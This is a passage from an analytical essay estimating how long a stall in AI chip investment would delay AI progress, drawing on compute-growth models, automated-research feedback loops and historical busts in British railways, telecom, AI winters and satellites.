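| 2-fold | 0.3 years | 1.0 years | 1.6 years |
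| 1.4-fold | 0.7 years | 2.0 years | 3.4 years |
| None | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |

By this rule, three years of flat spending in the earlier chip example would delay AI by about a year and a half, and three years of halved spending would delay it by about two years. If the compute stock shrank, the delay would be longer than the stall, because companies would have to rebuild what they had lost. Every milestone that AI would reach after the stall is delayed by the same amount, however hard it is.

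Part of the delay appears only after the stall has ended. When compute stops growing quickly, researchers still have their existing machines, so algorithmic progress slows only as improvements get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this adjustment because its half-life is only months while compute is growing fast. In a stall, it takes longer. The middle of the range for β in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is 0.65. With that value and a λ/β of 0.95, AI is about a year and a half behind at the end of the three-year stall with 1.4-fold growth, and it loses the other half-year afterwards.

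### What else improves algorithms

The two-year figure is based on the assumption that algorithmic progress depends entirely on experimental compute. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues also include researchers' labour. With a weight of two-thirds on labour, and OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, they calculate that halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

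Staff may have grown faster than that. Cunningham and colleagues cite two- to threefold annual growth at the leading developers between 2023 and 2025, though this counts all employees, not just researchers. The table applies the appendix's formula to different assumptions, with compute normally growing 2.8-fold a year.

| What drives algorithmic progress | Share of horizon growth that depends on compute growth | Cost of three years at 1.4-fold growth |
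|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute alone | 100% | 2.0 years |
| Compute, and staff growing 1.6-fold a year | 82% | 1.7 years |
| Compute, and staff growing 2.5-fold a year | 70% | 1.4 years |
| Nothing that the stall affects | 51% | 1.0 years |

In the two middle rows, developers keep hiring at the old rate throughout the stall. This is optimistic because the same investors pay for both staff and machines. If hiring slows as much as compute does, the delay goes back to two years.

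The bottom row depends on how fast algorithms improve, which nobody knows well. Whitfill and colleagues' data imply a 3.5-fold improvement a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of up to tenfold a year. If algorithms improved tenfold a year regardless of compute, the three-year stall would cause a delay of only about seven months.

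METR's model instead puts a weight of only 12% to 35% on labour and the rest on compute. At the middle of that range, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year, about 94% of horizon growth depends on compute, and the stall causes a 1.9-year delay. The weights in that model are essentially educated guesses, so the disagreement mostly reflects how little anyone has measured the relative contributions of labour and compute.

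### Algorithms that only pay off at scale

Algorithmic progress can depend on compute in two ways. Researchers need compute to develop and test their ideas, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out, and some ideas help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Whitfill and colleagues include the need for experiments in their model but assume that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale.

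One study estimated that the algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues later removed well-known improvements from a small model, one at a time and then together, to see how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. At that scale, all the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten in total.

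Experiments with models of different sizes accounted for more of the 22,000. The biggest change was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the type behind today's language models. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach modest performance and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77 times.

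Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 3,360-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency at 2023 scale. Measured in logarithms, 88% of that gain came from two changes whose value depends on scale: the switch to transformers, and the later discovery that developers should increase a model's size and its training data in equal proportion. If future gains are similar, a developer whose training runs stop growing will benefit much less from new algorithms, even if researchers invent them on schedule. The bottom row of the table would then underestimate the delay.

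These results involve a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They also cover only the initial training on text, and most of the measured gain comes from a single invention, so the results may not describe later progress. The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index normally assumes that algorithmic gains don't depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method, acknowledges that they might and leaves measuring this dependence for future work.

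Cunningham and colleagues accept that past algorithmic progress favoured large training runs, but they suggest that growing compute may be the reason. Researchers who expect ten times as many machines next year have little reason to look for algorithms that work best on the machines they have. If compute stopped growing, they could look for such algorithms, as academics with small budgets already do. This would reduce the delay caused by a long stall more than the delay caused by a short one, because redirecting research takes time.

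### Horizons have grown faster than the model predicts

Whitfill and colleagues fitted their model to a seven-month doubling time, but time horizons have since grown faster. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and the UK AI Security Institute later estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling about every four months.

If only compute mattered, its growth would have had to speed up in proportion to the growth of models' horizons. OpenAI's research compute used to grow about as fast as its models' horizons, roughly 3.3-fold a year. It would have to grow eightfold a year to explain horizons doubling every four months, and 17-fold a year to explain them doubling every 89 days.

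Compute has grown faster, though probably not that fast. If the earlier estimates of spending growth and chip performance are right, OpenAI's computing power grows about 4.5-fold a year and Anthropic's about sixfold. At those rates, the model predicts doubling times of 5.6 and 4.7 months. Compute growth could explain between a third and two-thirds of the speed-up to four months, and a smaller share of the speed-up to 89 days. These shares may be too high, because the spending includes computing for customers.

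How long a stall delays progress depends on the source of the extra growth. Reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check may have produced a large one-time gain. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* treats this gain as moving the trend forward by one year. In that case, horizons will eventually return to growing in line with compute, and the two-year estimate still holds. If the extra growth instead comes from something lasting that doesn't need more machines, such as AI systems helping with research, then between 72% and 86% of a four-month doubling time depends on compute, and the three-year stall causes a delay of roughly a year and a half.

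### If AI can do the research itself

A software-only loop would be the most serious problem for the delay rule because it needs no extra hardware. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, so even a million brilliant AI researchers would not speed it up. Whitfill and colleagues accept that their forecasts apply only until such a loop begins, if it ever does.

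Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the feedback loop between AI capabilities and AI research is to sustaining an acceleration. Gaining one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index requires algorithms to become about 15% more efficient. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so a 15% efficiency gain takes about 15% more research effort. The loop can therefore sustain an acceleration if each one-point gain makes research more than 15% more productive.

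So far the gain seems smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point if AI gave them no help when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found a 1.4- to 2-fold gain, or 2% to 4% per point over the same range.

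A loop at 9% still speeds up progress. Each improvement in algorithms leads to another about 0.6 times as large, then another 0.36 times as large, for a total of about 2.5 times the original improvement. But each series dies out, so continued progress needs something outside the loop to start new ones, and growing compute does much of this. AI progress therefore still depends on compute, although a loop below the threshold makes it faster and makes it fade more slowly when compute stops growing.

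The gain per point seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In a test that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

There is also evidence that AI research runs out of easy gains quickly. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly.

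Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls a shortage of compute the best objection to a self-sustaining loop, but suggests that it may not stop the loop until its late stages. METR's timelines model can be used to estimate how much automation makes up for missing compute. Automating a share f of research tasks multiplies researchers' labour by 1/(1 − f) in the model, so automating 99% of tasks is like having 100 times as many researchers. But labour has such a small weight that, with values from the middle of METR's ranges, research output rises only about 2.6-fold. Compute growth at the model's initial rate of 2.6-fold a year would raise research output by the same amount in about 18 months.

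The length of the delay also depends on the order of events. If the loop passes its threshold before investors cut back, developers could keep accelerating with the machines they have, and the delay rule would greatly overstate the time lost. If the stall comes first, it delays the threshold like any other milestone.

### Why estimates range from months to a decade

In *AI stocks could crash*, Todd thought that a 50% fall in AI share prices might modestly lengthen his estimate of the time to transformative AI, by a couple of years. Under the delay rule, three years of halved chip spending would cause about the same delay, though that is a much more severe event than a fall in share prices. But Todd's estimate also treats a crash as evidence. If it showed that markets had become less optimistic about how soon businesses will use AI, he would expect transformative AI later even if the crash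 itself caused no delay.

A funding squeeze could also change what AI companies work on. *Finance and AI Timelines* argues that a bear market would push them towards products that make money soon, such as customer-service agents, and away from building AI researchers. It doesn't estimate the delay, but the model gives a rough figure. If a developer permanently cuts the share of its compute that goes to research from a half to a third, it loses about five months, which is how long growth at 2.8-fold a year takes to make up for the smaller share. The delay could be longer if the company also reassigned its best researchers. One commenter replied that a bear market would hardly affect the trajectory, because today's hardware and software have enormous untapped potential.

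*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* also expects a short delay, of at most two years. It forecasts that the performance the older trend predicted for 2030 will arrive between 2030 and 2032. At that level, AI would do one-month tasks at 50% reliability but not yet at 80%. This is more optimistic than Whitfill and colleagues' forecast partly because it includes the one-year gain from reinforcement learning. It also assumes that developers first build five-gigawatt data-centre campuses, which an investment stall could prevent. Each campus would need about $140 billion of computing equipment and $60 billion of buildings and power supply.

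Slower compute growth barely delays AI progress in METR's timelines model, mainly because the slowdown comes late. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then slows gradually, but the median forecast is still that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in 2032. The author thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless somebody deliberately slows AI down or progress "hits a wall". The author's example of a wall is a slowdown in both compute and staff around 2030, with no new breakthroughs and nothing new worth spending on. A long investment stall would cause that slowdown, perhaps several years sooner.

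The longest delays come from permanent slowdowns. *Slowdown After 2028* expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, and concludes that repeating the progress of the roughly six years of scaling since ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. The arithmetic is the same as in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast. At a third or a quarter of the speed, six years of progress takes 18 to 24 years. The essay also expects developers to have run out of new natural text to train on. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, quoted in *What happens if we have another AI winter*, similarly thinks that human-level AI could take quite a long time if it doesn't arrive before scaling reaches its limits.

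The estimate of about a decade comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts when AI will fully automate coding. With inputs that put this milestone in 2030, stopping all growth in training and experimental compute at the start of 2027 delays it to 2039. The same freeze causes a much longer delay in Whitfill and colleagues' model, where the roughly three years of progress still needed would take about 20 years if β is 0.3 and about a century if it is 0.65. The delay is shorter in the AI Futures Model because developers keep hiring people during the freeze and AI does more and more of the research.

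The delay depends even more on when compute stops growing than on the choice of model. In the AI Futures Model, the delay to full automation of coding falls from about nine years to only about one if compute stops growing at the start of 2029 instead of 2027. By 2029, developers already own most of the machines they need, and AI needs much less improvement to automate coding.

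## What earlier investment collapses did to their technologies

How far a stall sets back progress depends on how long it lasts. Nobody can know in advance how long an AI stall would last, but investors have abandoned promising technologies before. For some of those technologies, there are good records of how much investors had spent, when investment resumed and what people did with the technology in the meantime.

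### British railways

Britain built its railways in three booms, in the 1830s, 1840s and 1860s, almost entirely with private money. The second boom peaked in 1847, when railway investment reached 7.3% of GDP, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). By comparison, the $828 billion that five technology companies plan to spend in 2026 is a little under 3% of US GDP of roughly $30 trillion.

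| | Investment in the year | Miles in service | Revenue | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2,441 | £6.1 million | £2,499 |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 3,945 | £8.4 million | £2,129 |
| 1848 | £33.1 million | 5,345 | £9.8 million | £1,833 |
| 1850 | £13.1 million | 6,621 | £12.7 million | £1,918 |
| 1852 | £9.7 million | 7,336 | £15.0 million | £2,045 |
| 1856 | £9.0 million | 8,707 | £22.0 million | £2,527 |

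Investment in British railways fell by 78% in five years and then stayed near £10 million for the rest of the decade. Over the same five years, the network almost doubled and revenue rose by 79%. Passenger numbers and freight both more than doubled between 1850 and 1860, according to figures from Ville (2004) in *Construction of the rail network in Britain, 1830-1900*.

Much of the early growth came from lines already half built. Odlyzko explains that shareholders had lost their enthusiasm by 1850 but preferred a small return on a finished line to nothing on an abandoned one. The mileage opened each year therefore peaked in 1848, a year after spending did. It then fell from 1,182 miles to 269 in three years, according to NBER's *Increases in Length of Railway Line Opened for Traffic for Great Britain*.

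The railway network kept growing in the 1850s, but much more slowly than before. It grew by about 30% a year between 1845 and 1848, more than doubling in three years, but by less than 5% a year from 1850 to 1856. After 1848, it took about twelve years to double again. If computing power followed the same path, it would still reach a new record every year, but AI progress would slow severely.

The railway network could not have kept growing at 30% a year. At that rate, it would have passed 20,000 miles by about 1853, but it peaked at roughly that length around 1914. Some of the slowdown after 1848 would therefore have happened even if investors had stayed patient.

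Railway investment didn't return to its 1847 level in the next boom. It peaked at about £30 million in 1865, when the economy was 50% larger than in 1847, according to *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (Odlyzko, 2024). Investors in the 1840s had hoped for dividends of 10% a year, but ordinary railway shares paid an average of 1.83% in 1850, less than government bonds. Odlyzko sums up the situation by 1860 as one in which everybody wanted railways but nobody wanted to invest in them.

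Promoters got round this by selling bonds and preference shares, which pay a fixed return before ordinary shareholders get anything, and by hiding how little ordinary capital backed them. The scheme collapsed in the crashes of 1866 and 1867, and by 1869 investment had fallen back to about a quarter of its peak.

The railway boom of the 1830s ended much better for investors. Investment fell by 56% between 1839 and 1843, while the network doubled, and investment passed its old peak in 1845. Most of the lines had turned out to be profitable, and Odlyzko (2010) argues in *This time is different* that this was a rare speculative mania that rewarded its investors. Two busts in one industry are a small sample, but they suggest that investors come back sooner when the first round of assets is profitable, and that the assets' usefulness to everybody else matters less. In 1855 The Economist called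 the railways an honour to the country but added that "commercially, they are great failures".

Poor returns don't stop investment altogether. *How Good Was The Profitability Of British Railways, 1870-1912?* (Mitchell, Chambers and Crafts, 2009) finds that the railways generally earned less than their cost of capital after the mid-1870s, yet the companies still usually opened 100 to 300 miles of line a year for the rest of the century. That was enough to maintain and slowly extend a railway network, but a comparable level of investment would be far too little for AI.

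### The telecom bust

The telecom boom of the late 1990s relied on builders' false belief that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing at least tenfold a year. Traffic was doubling about once a year, as Odlyzko explains in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* At that rate, a forecast of tenfold annual growth is more than a hundred times too high after three years. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) cites an estimate that 85% to 95% of the fibre-optic cable in American networks was unused at the peak.

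The research firm RHK put the capital spending of North American wireline carriers at $92 billion in 2000 and $66 billion in 2001, and forecast $53 billion for 2002, 42% below 2000. It expected a rebound in late 2002 or early 2003, according to Compound Semiconductor's *RHK Sees Rebound In North American Service Provider Capital Expenditures In 2003*.

Infonetics, which counted a different set of companies, found that North American carriers cut spending by another 22% in 2003, Network World reported. Carriers' worldwide spending didn't start growing again until 2004, when several types of American carrier were still cutting, according to Lightwave's *Telecom-carrier capex on the rise* (2004).

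Worldwide, carriers' capital spending dropped from about 31% of their service revenue in 2000 to about 20% in 2003, according to Lightwave's *Service-provider capex budgets improving*. Revenue was roughly flat, so spending must have fallen by about a third. The date when spending regained its 2000 peak is less clear. RHK, which had been too optimistic about the rebound, forecast about $80 billion for 2005, still 13% below 2000.

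Official figures cover a much broader group and show a milder fall. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Annual Capital Expenditures* reports that capital spending by all American businesses fell by 4.5% in 2001 and 10% in 2002. Later Bureau figures put this spending at $1,161 billion in 2000, $975 billion in 2003 and $1,146 billion in 2005, still slightly below its 2000 level.

The telecom crash barely slowed the growth of internet traffic. Traffic had nearly doubled every year since 1997 and was still growing at close to that rate in 2003, according to *Internet Traffic Growth* (2003). Network builders such as WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, but their cables stayed in the ground, and bandwidth became so cheap that new companies could build businesses on it.

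Internet traffic could keep doubling after the telecom bust because the industry had already built far more fibre than anyone needed. The bust is the favourite example of people who expect an AI crash to be harmless, but the comparison depends on that surplus. Computing power for running AI models is scarce, as Goswami argues, although many companies leave more than half the capacity of their own AI chips idle. An investment stall that began during a shortage would slow AI much sooner than the telecom bust slowed the internet.

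A glut protects users but also gives investors a good reason not to invest. Goswami says the spare fibre took about a decade to absorb. With 5% to 15% of all fibre in use and traffic doubling each year, the network should have been full in three or four years. It probably took longer because better equipment let each fibre carry more data, so the glut grew even after companies stopped laying cable.

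### The AI winters

Funders have pulled out of AI twice before, in periods now known as AI winters. *When it all comes crashing down*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, dates these winters to the 1970s and 1980s and describes the booms that preceded them as far smaller than the one that followed ChatGPT.

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council. He concluded that AI had fallen well short of its promises, partly because methods that worked on toy problems failed on problems with far more possibilities. Britain then stopped supporting AI research at most of its universities. DARPA, the US defence research agency, also cut back in the mid-1970s, when it wanted projects with a clearer military use and was disappointed by its work on speech recognition.

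AI funding recovered in the early 1980s. Japan announced an ambitious programme to build "fifth-generation" computers, and in 1983 Britain responded with its Alvey programme and DARPA with its Strategic Computing Initiative. Companies also bought expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules to a task such as configuring a computer order. Many of these systems ran on expensive machines designed for Lisp, the programming language that AI researchers preferred.

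The market for Lisp machines collapsed around 1987 because ordinary workstations could run the same software for less. Expert systems had also proved costly to maintain, since each change in the business meant rewriting rules, and they failed badly on cases their developers hadn't foreseen. DARPA cut its AI funding again about the same time.

Reliable yearly spending totals for these periods are scarce, so the size of the cuts is hard to compare with the railway or telecom figures. The British downturn lasted about ten years, from Lighthill's report to the Alvey programme. When the second winter ended depends on what counts as recovery. Funding recovered gradually during the 1990s, but investors didn't become very enthusiastic about AI until neural networks started winning image-recognition contests in 2012.

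Progress continued through both AI winters. In 1986 researchers popularised backpropagation, the method that still trains neural networks, and by the end of the decade a neural network could read handwritten digits. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. All of this benefited from computers that got faster and cheaper every year. Offices, banks, scientists and gamers paid for that improvement, and AI investors contributed little.

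Those buyers can't fund the development of AI's chips in the same way now, because AI companies have become the main customers for the most advanced ones. A fall in AI spending would therefore also reduce the money for developing the next generation of chips, so judging by the AI winters probably underestimates the harm a stall would do.

In one respect, the earlier collapses in AI funding make a stall today look more dangerous than it would be. Early AI research depended on a few government agencies, and one unfavourable review could end it in most of a country. OpenAI and Anthropic have paying customers, so they would still have a business if investors stopped funding them.

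### Investors who stayed away

Railways, the internet and AI are famous examples because all three eventually succeeded. A history written in 1995 might have listed AI among the failures. A fair estimate of how long stalls last also has to include technologies that people seldom cite.

Iridium spent around $6 billion on a network of low-orbit satellites for mobile phones, launched its service in November 1998 and filed for bankruptcy nine months later. According to Caslon Analytics, private investors bought the company for $25 million, 0.4% of what it had cost. Its rivals Globalstar, ICO and Orbcomm also went bankrupt. The satellites kept working, but ordinary mobile phones had taken most of the customers. Large-scale investment in low-orbit communications returned only about twenty years later, around 2019, when launch costs had fallen steeply and SpaceX began launching its Starlink network.

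American utilities ordered no new nuclear reactors for about three decades after 1978. Concorde stopped flying in 2003, and no airline has carried passengers at supersonic speed since. Both technologies worked but cost too much for what customers got, and political opposition to reactors and noise rules for supersonic flight made the problem worse.

AI looks more like railways than like Concorde, because millions of people already use it and its price for a given level of performance keeps falling. But AI could remain in wide use and still stall before becoming transformative, if investors decide that today's models are a good business but that spending ten times as much on the next generation isn't. Similarly, British railways became part of everyday life even though investment didn't return to its boom level for at least eighteen years.

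### What is left after a bust

Investment bubbles can leave useful assets behind. Railway land is still valuable after more than a century, and the ducts that hold fibre last for decades. Shane Greenstein, a Harvard economist, told Transformer that companies are building AI data centres to last perhaps only three to five years. That estimate is more plausible for the chips than for the buildings.

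After the telecom bust, newcomers bought fibre for almost nothing and used it for decades. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, doubts that cheap three-year-old chips would help newcomers in the same way, because established companies could still afford the latest ones.

Greenstein adds that AI data centres are poorly suited to other work and are often built far from users, where land and power are cheap. The distance matters little for most AI services, however. A reader replied that a message takes about 51 milliseconds to get from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT takes about half a second to start answering.

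Carlota Perez, who studies technological revolutions, rejects the comparison with railways. She told Transformer that true infrastructure opens up markets, whereas an AI data centre is production capacity, more like an expensive steel plant. If she is right, a stall would leave the industry with old data centres that could keep producing what they already produce but would do little for the next generation of AI.

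One advantage of short asset lives is that excess capacity disappears sooner after a bust. If companies are left with twice the capacity their customers want and demand then stays flat, the excess lasts about three years when a fifth of the chips wear out each year. It lasts more than thirteen years when only 5% of the capacity wears out each year, as might be the case for cable. Chip buyers should therefore start buying again sooner than telecom carriers did, provided they still have the money.

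### Who could afford to come back

The railways of the 1840s raised most of their money by selling ordinary shares, which made up 62% of their capital at the end of 1850. The rest was preference shares and bonds, on which the companies hardly ever defaulted. Shareholders lost heavily, but a company can cut its dividend without going bankrupt, so the same firms survived to finish their lines. Telecom builders, by contrast, had borrowed heavily from the start. When their revenue fell short, many failed, and the survivors cut investment to restore their profits.

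The large cloud companies entered the AI boom with profitable businesses that had nothing to do with AI. Goswami treats this as the main difference from the dotcom era. It should shorten a stall, because companies whose profits survive a bust can start buying again when they choose. But the advantage is shrinking. In June 2025, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle were spending a record 60% of their operating cash flow on capital expenditure, according to the Bulletin. By 2026 their capital expenditure exceeded their operating cash flow, and weaker firms in the industry were relying on debt and supplier guarantees.

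### How long a stall might last

If a stall ends when spending starts growing properly again, the telecom stall lasted about three years, from 2001 to 2003. The railway stall after 1839 lasted about five years, Britain's first AI winter about ten, and the railway stall after 1847 about fourteen, until the early 1860s. The stalls in satellites and nuclear power lasted twenty to thirty years.

The table below applies the chip-stock calculation from the earlier example to three of these busts, to estimate how much time AI would lose if spending on AI chips followed the same path as spending in each bust. It keeps the example's other assumptions, including normal growth of 2.8-fold a year.

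| Spending path | Period | Growth of AI's compute stock | Growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American wireline carriers after 2000, with a flat third year | 3 years | 3.3-fold | 1.8 years |
| British railways after 1839 | 4 years | 4.1-fold | 2.6 years |
| British railways after 1847 | 5 years | 3.3-fold | 3.9 years |

Even after a bust as bad as the railway bust of 1847, AI computing power would more than triple in five years, because chips keep improving in a way that rails did not. But the normal trend would have produced that increase in a little over a year. Each further year at the lower level of spending would add about eight months to the delay, so a stall as long as the one after 1847 would cause a delay of about ten years, if the normal trend could have continued for that long.

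These figures are most useful for ruling out extreme views. Investors have rarely returned within a year or two of heavy losses, so a forecast that includes a crash should usually allow at least three years for investment to recover. For AI, a stall of three to five years seems the most reasonable guess, because the industry has paying customers, fast-ageing chips and some very rich buyers. A stall of ten years or more is also too likely to ignore, especially if the data centres now being built prove as unprofitable as the railways of the 1840s.

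We can't infer much from the range about what would bring investors back. Railway investment had to wait for traffic to grow, and satellite investment had to wait for cheaper rockets. A railway engineer in 1850 couldn't have done much to make another line from London to York worth building. AI researchers, however, can keep working with the computers they have during a slump, and one of them might discover something that gives investors a reason to return.

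## How a stall changes the takeoff that follows

When investors return after a stall, developers own fewer machines than they would have on the old trend, but they have better algorithms. The shortage of machines delays takeoff, though the better algorithms may make it faster once it starts.

### Restarting from a lower level

In the earlier example, companies halve their spending on AI chips and keep it there for three years, while the compute stock grows from 155 to 441 units. Suppose spending then doubles every year, as it did in the boom.

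| | Compute stock | Growth during the year | Years behind the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3, the last of the stall | 441 | 1.4× | 2.0 |
| Year 4 | 789 | 1.8× | 2.4 |
| Year 5 | 1,765 | 2.2× | 2.6 |
| Year 6 | 4,707 | 2.7× | 2.7 |

The delay keeps growing after the stall ends. In Year 3 the industry buys 137 units of computing power, a sixteenth of what it would have bought had the boom continued. Purchases that grow 2.8-fold a year take 2.7 years to grow sixteenfold. The delay rule gave only two years because it assumes that the stock returns to its normal growth rate immediately.

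To get back to the old trend by the end of Year 4, the stock would have to grow 22-fold in one year. Even with the slower trend and faster chip improvement that Epoch AI measured, it would have to grow about 13-fold. Chip factories couldn't supply that. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* considers an all-out global effort to expand chip production, and he would be surprised if output doubled in less than 21 months. AI chip production can grow faster than total chip production if factories convert lines that now make other chips, but the number of those lines is limited.

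A partial catch-up is more plausible. If spending tripled for two years before going back to doubling, the industry would recover about nine months of the 2.7 years. Spending on AI chips did triple in 2024, though from a much smaller base.

A single developer could recover faster than the industry. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* (LLMs are large language models, the type behind ChatGPT) expects companies such as Google to survive a bust in decent shape. They could then hire the best researchers from failed rivals and take over data-centre sites that were almost ready. The commenter thinks revenue of $40 billion to $80 billion would cover the two to four gigawatts of training compute that one company needs by 2030 to stay within the range of outcomes he expects. Google has spent that much on data centres for years. If he is right, a bust might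 delay the leading developer much less than everybody else and leave it with fewer competitors.

Small projects can restart almost immediately. Epoch AI notes that Google Cloud lets customers reserve chips between six hours and three days ahead, and that cloud companies often rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips for weeks or months. A researcher with a promising idea could test it long before anyone finished a new data centre.

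### A later start and a faster takeoff

Davidson calculates the length of takeoff by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute full automation needs than 20% automation, which he puts at about 10,000 times as much. A stall that ends before takeoff begins leaves the distance unchanged but can change the speed, because it affects how much of the world's computing power the largest training run already uses.

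When Davidson wrote, he thought developers could make the largest training run 1,000 to 10,000 times bigger just by giving it more of the world's existing chips, up to his limit of about a tenth of them. He expected that factor to shrink to between 10 and 100 by 2030, because budgets for the largest run would grow much faster than the world's stock of chips. Developers who have already scaled up this way as far as they can before takeoff can't do it again to make takeoff faster. In his most extreme scenario, one company buys most of a year's output from Nvidia or TSMC, trains a model with 100 times as much compute as any before it, and goes through most of takeoff in one jump.

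Davidson calls scaling up early a "sure-fire way" to avoid such a jump, but says it could also trigger wake-up and so bring advanced AI forward by many years. Low spending before takeoff makes such a jump more likely because it leaves more of the scaling for later.

Training runs still seem to have a fair amount of room to grow. Running a tenth of the AI chips in service at the end of 2025 for a year would cost about $25 billion at $2 per chip per hour, roughly fifty times the safety report's estimate of the cost of a current frontier training run.

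How much of this room a stall preserves depends on how much algorithms improve in the meantime. Suppose compute in the largest run normally grows fivefold a year, algorithms get three times as efficient each year, and takeoff would start in three years if spending never stalled. During the stall, compute in the largest run grows only 1.4-fold a year, thanks to better chips, while algorithms keep improving at the same rate. The world's chip stock changes as it did in the earlier example.

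| At the start of takeoff, compared with today | No stall | Three-year stall |
|---|---|---|
| Years until the start | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 27× | 127× |
| Compute in the largest run | 125× | 27× |
| World's stock of AI chips | 22× | 7× |
| Share of that stock in the largest run | 5.7× | 3.7× |

The stall delays the start of takeoff by 1.4 years, but at that point the largest training run could grow about 13-fold by taking more of the world's chips, compared with ninefold without the stall. This extra room equals about five months of growth at the pace Davidson expects once the largest run has reached its limit. Takeoff is therefore a little shorter, but full automation still arrives later than it would have without the stall.

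That result depends on algorithms improving at full speed while money is short. If they improve only 1.4-fold a year during the stall, roughly the rate expected if progress depended entirely on experimental compute, takeoff starts after 5.3 years instead of 4.4. By then developers have had more than two years of renewed spending growth, and the largest run uses a slightly bigger share of the world's chips than it would have without a stall. This leaves no extra room to scale up, so takeoff comes later and is no faster.

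Chips might not improve on schedule during a stall either. In Davidson's model, performance per dollar depends on the total the industry has spent on chip research, and each doubling of that total produces about 5.2 doublings of performance per dollar. If chipmakers halved their research budgets for three years, they would lose about a year and a half of progress. Later spending couldn't quickly make up the loss, because one year's budget is small next to the accumulated total. Davidson finds that when research spending starts growing faster, chips take more than ten years to reach the full new pace of improvement, though a large one-off increase in budgets would shorten the wait.

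Nvidia and TSMC are very profitable, so they might not cut their research budgets during a stall. Chip buyers could also be the only ones to cut back, while developers keep most of their researchers. That kind of stall is the most likely to produce a faster takeoff.

### Before or after AI does the research

How long a stall delays takeoff also depends on how much AI research AI can do when the stall begins. In Davidson's middle scenario, takeoff lasts 5 years if AI helps with research and the wider economy, and 14 years if it doesn't. Early on, AI provides little of this help, so a developer that loses its funding has little to make up for the machines it can't buy. Later, AI's help might make up for much of that shortage.

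The case for thinking that a late stall would hardly matter rests on the software-only loop. From rather poor data, Davidson estimates that each doubling of the total research ever done on algorithms makes them more efficient by 1.25 doublings. Suppose AI does all of this research, and algorithms that are twice as efficient let a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. With returns of r doublings, each doubling of efficiency then takes

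2^(1/r) ÷ 2

times as long as the one before. At r = 1.25 that is 0.87, so if the first doubling takes a year, the fifth takes seven months, without anyone buying another chip. At r = 0.8 it is 1.19, and the fifth doubling takes two years. The threshold is r = 1, uncomfortably close to Davidson's estimate, and his model also assumes that r falls as algorithms approach their limits.

The calculation includes researchers but not the computing power they need for experiments. Anyone who thinks this computing power is the scarcer input will expect a stall to hurt progress at any stage. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025) illustrates this view with an alternative to the *AI 2027* scenario that accepts most of its technical assumptions but changes the politics. Yitz describes the alternative as semi-plausible and doesn't consider it the most likely future.

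In Yitz's scenario, a trade war in 2025 turns into a depression. Most AI companies shut down or nearly do, and the leading American developer only quadruples its computing power. Late in 2026, China invades Taiwan, and TSMC engineers destroy their own factory to keep China from taking it. Replacement factories will take more than four years to build. By early 2027, the leading Chinese developer has a model somewhat better than its best human researcher, but the model's copies think so much alike that thousands of them are worth about ten extremely fast colleagues. Research goes three times as fast, but by the end of 2027 progress has become very slow.

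Only the first part of this story is an investment stall, since a war causes the later shortage of chips. The slowdown also depends on the copies thinking alike, which one commenter called very questionable and an important crux. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, complained that the story ends before the interesting part, when the new factories open. If researchers had spent four years improving algorithms on a fixed number of machines and then received many new chips, takeoff could be very fast.

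Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the same scenario, thought that whether a stall happens at all might depend on automated research. If AI agents became reliable enough to do AI research in 2026 or 2027, revenue and investment would rise steeply. If they didn't, he expected spending to stay at around $100 billion per training system for several years, with further growth coming only from better chips. He thought that even the leading companies couldn't know in April 2025 which would happen.

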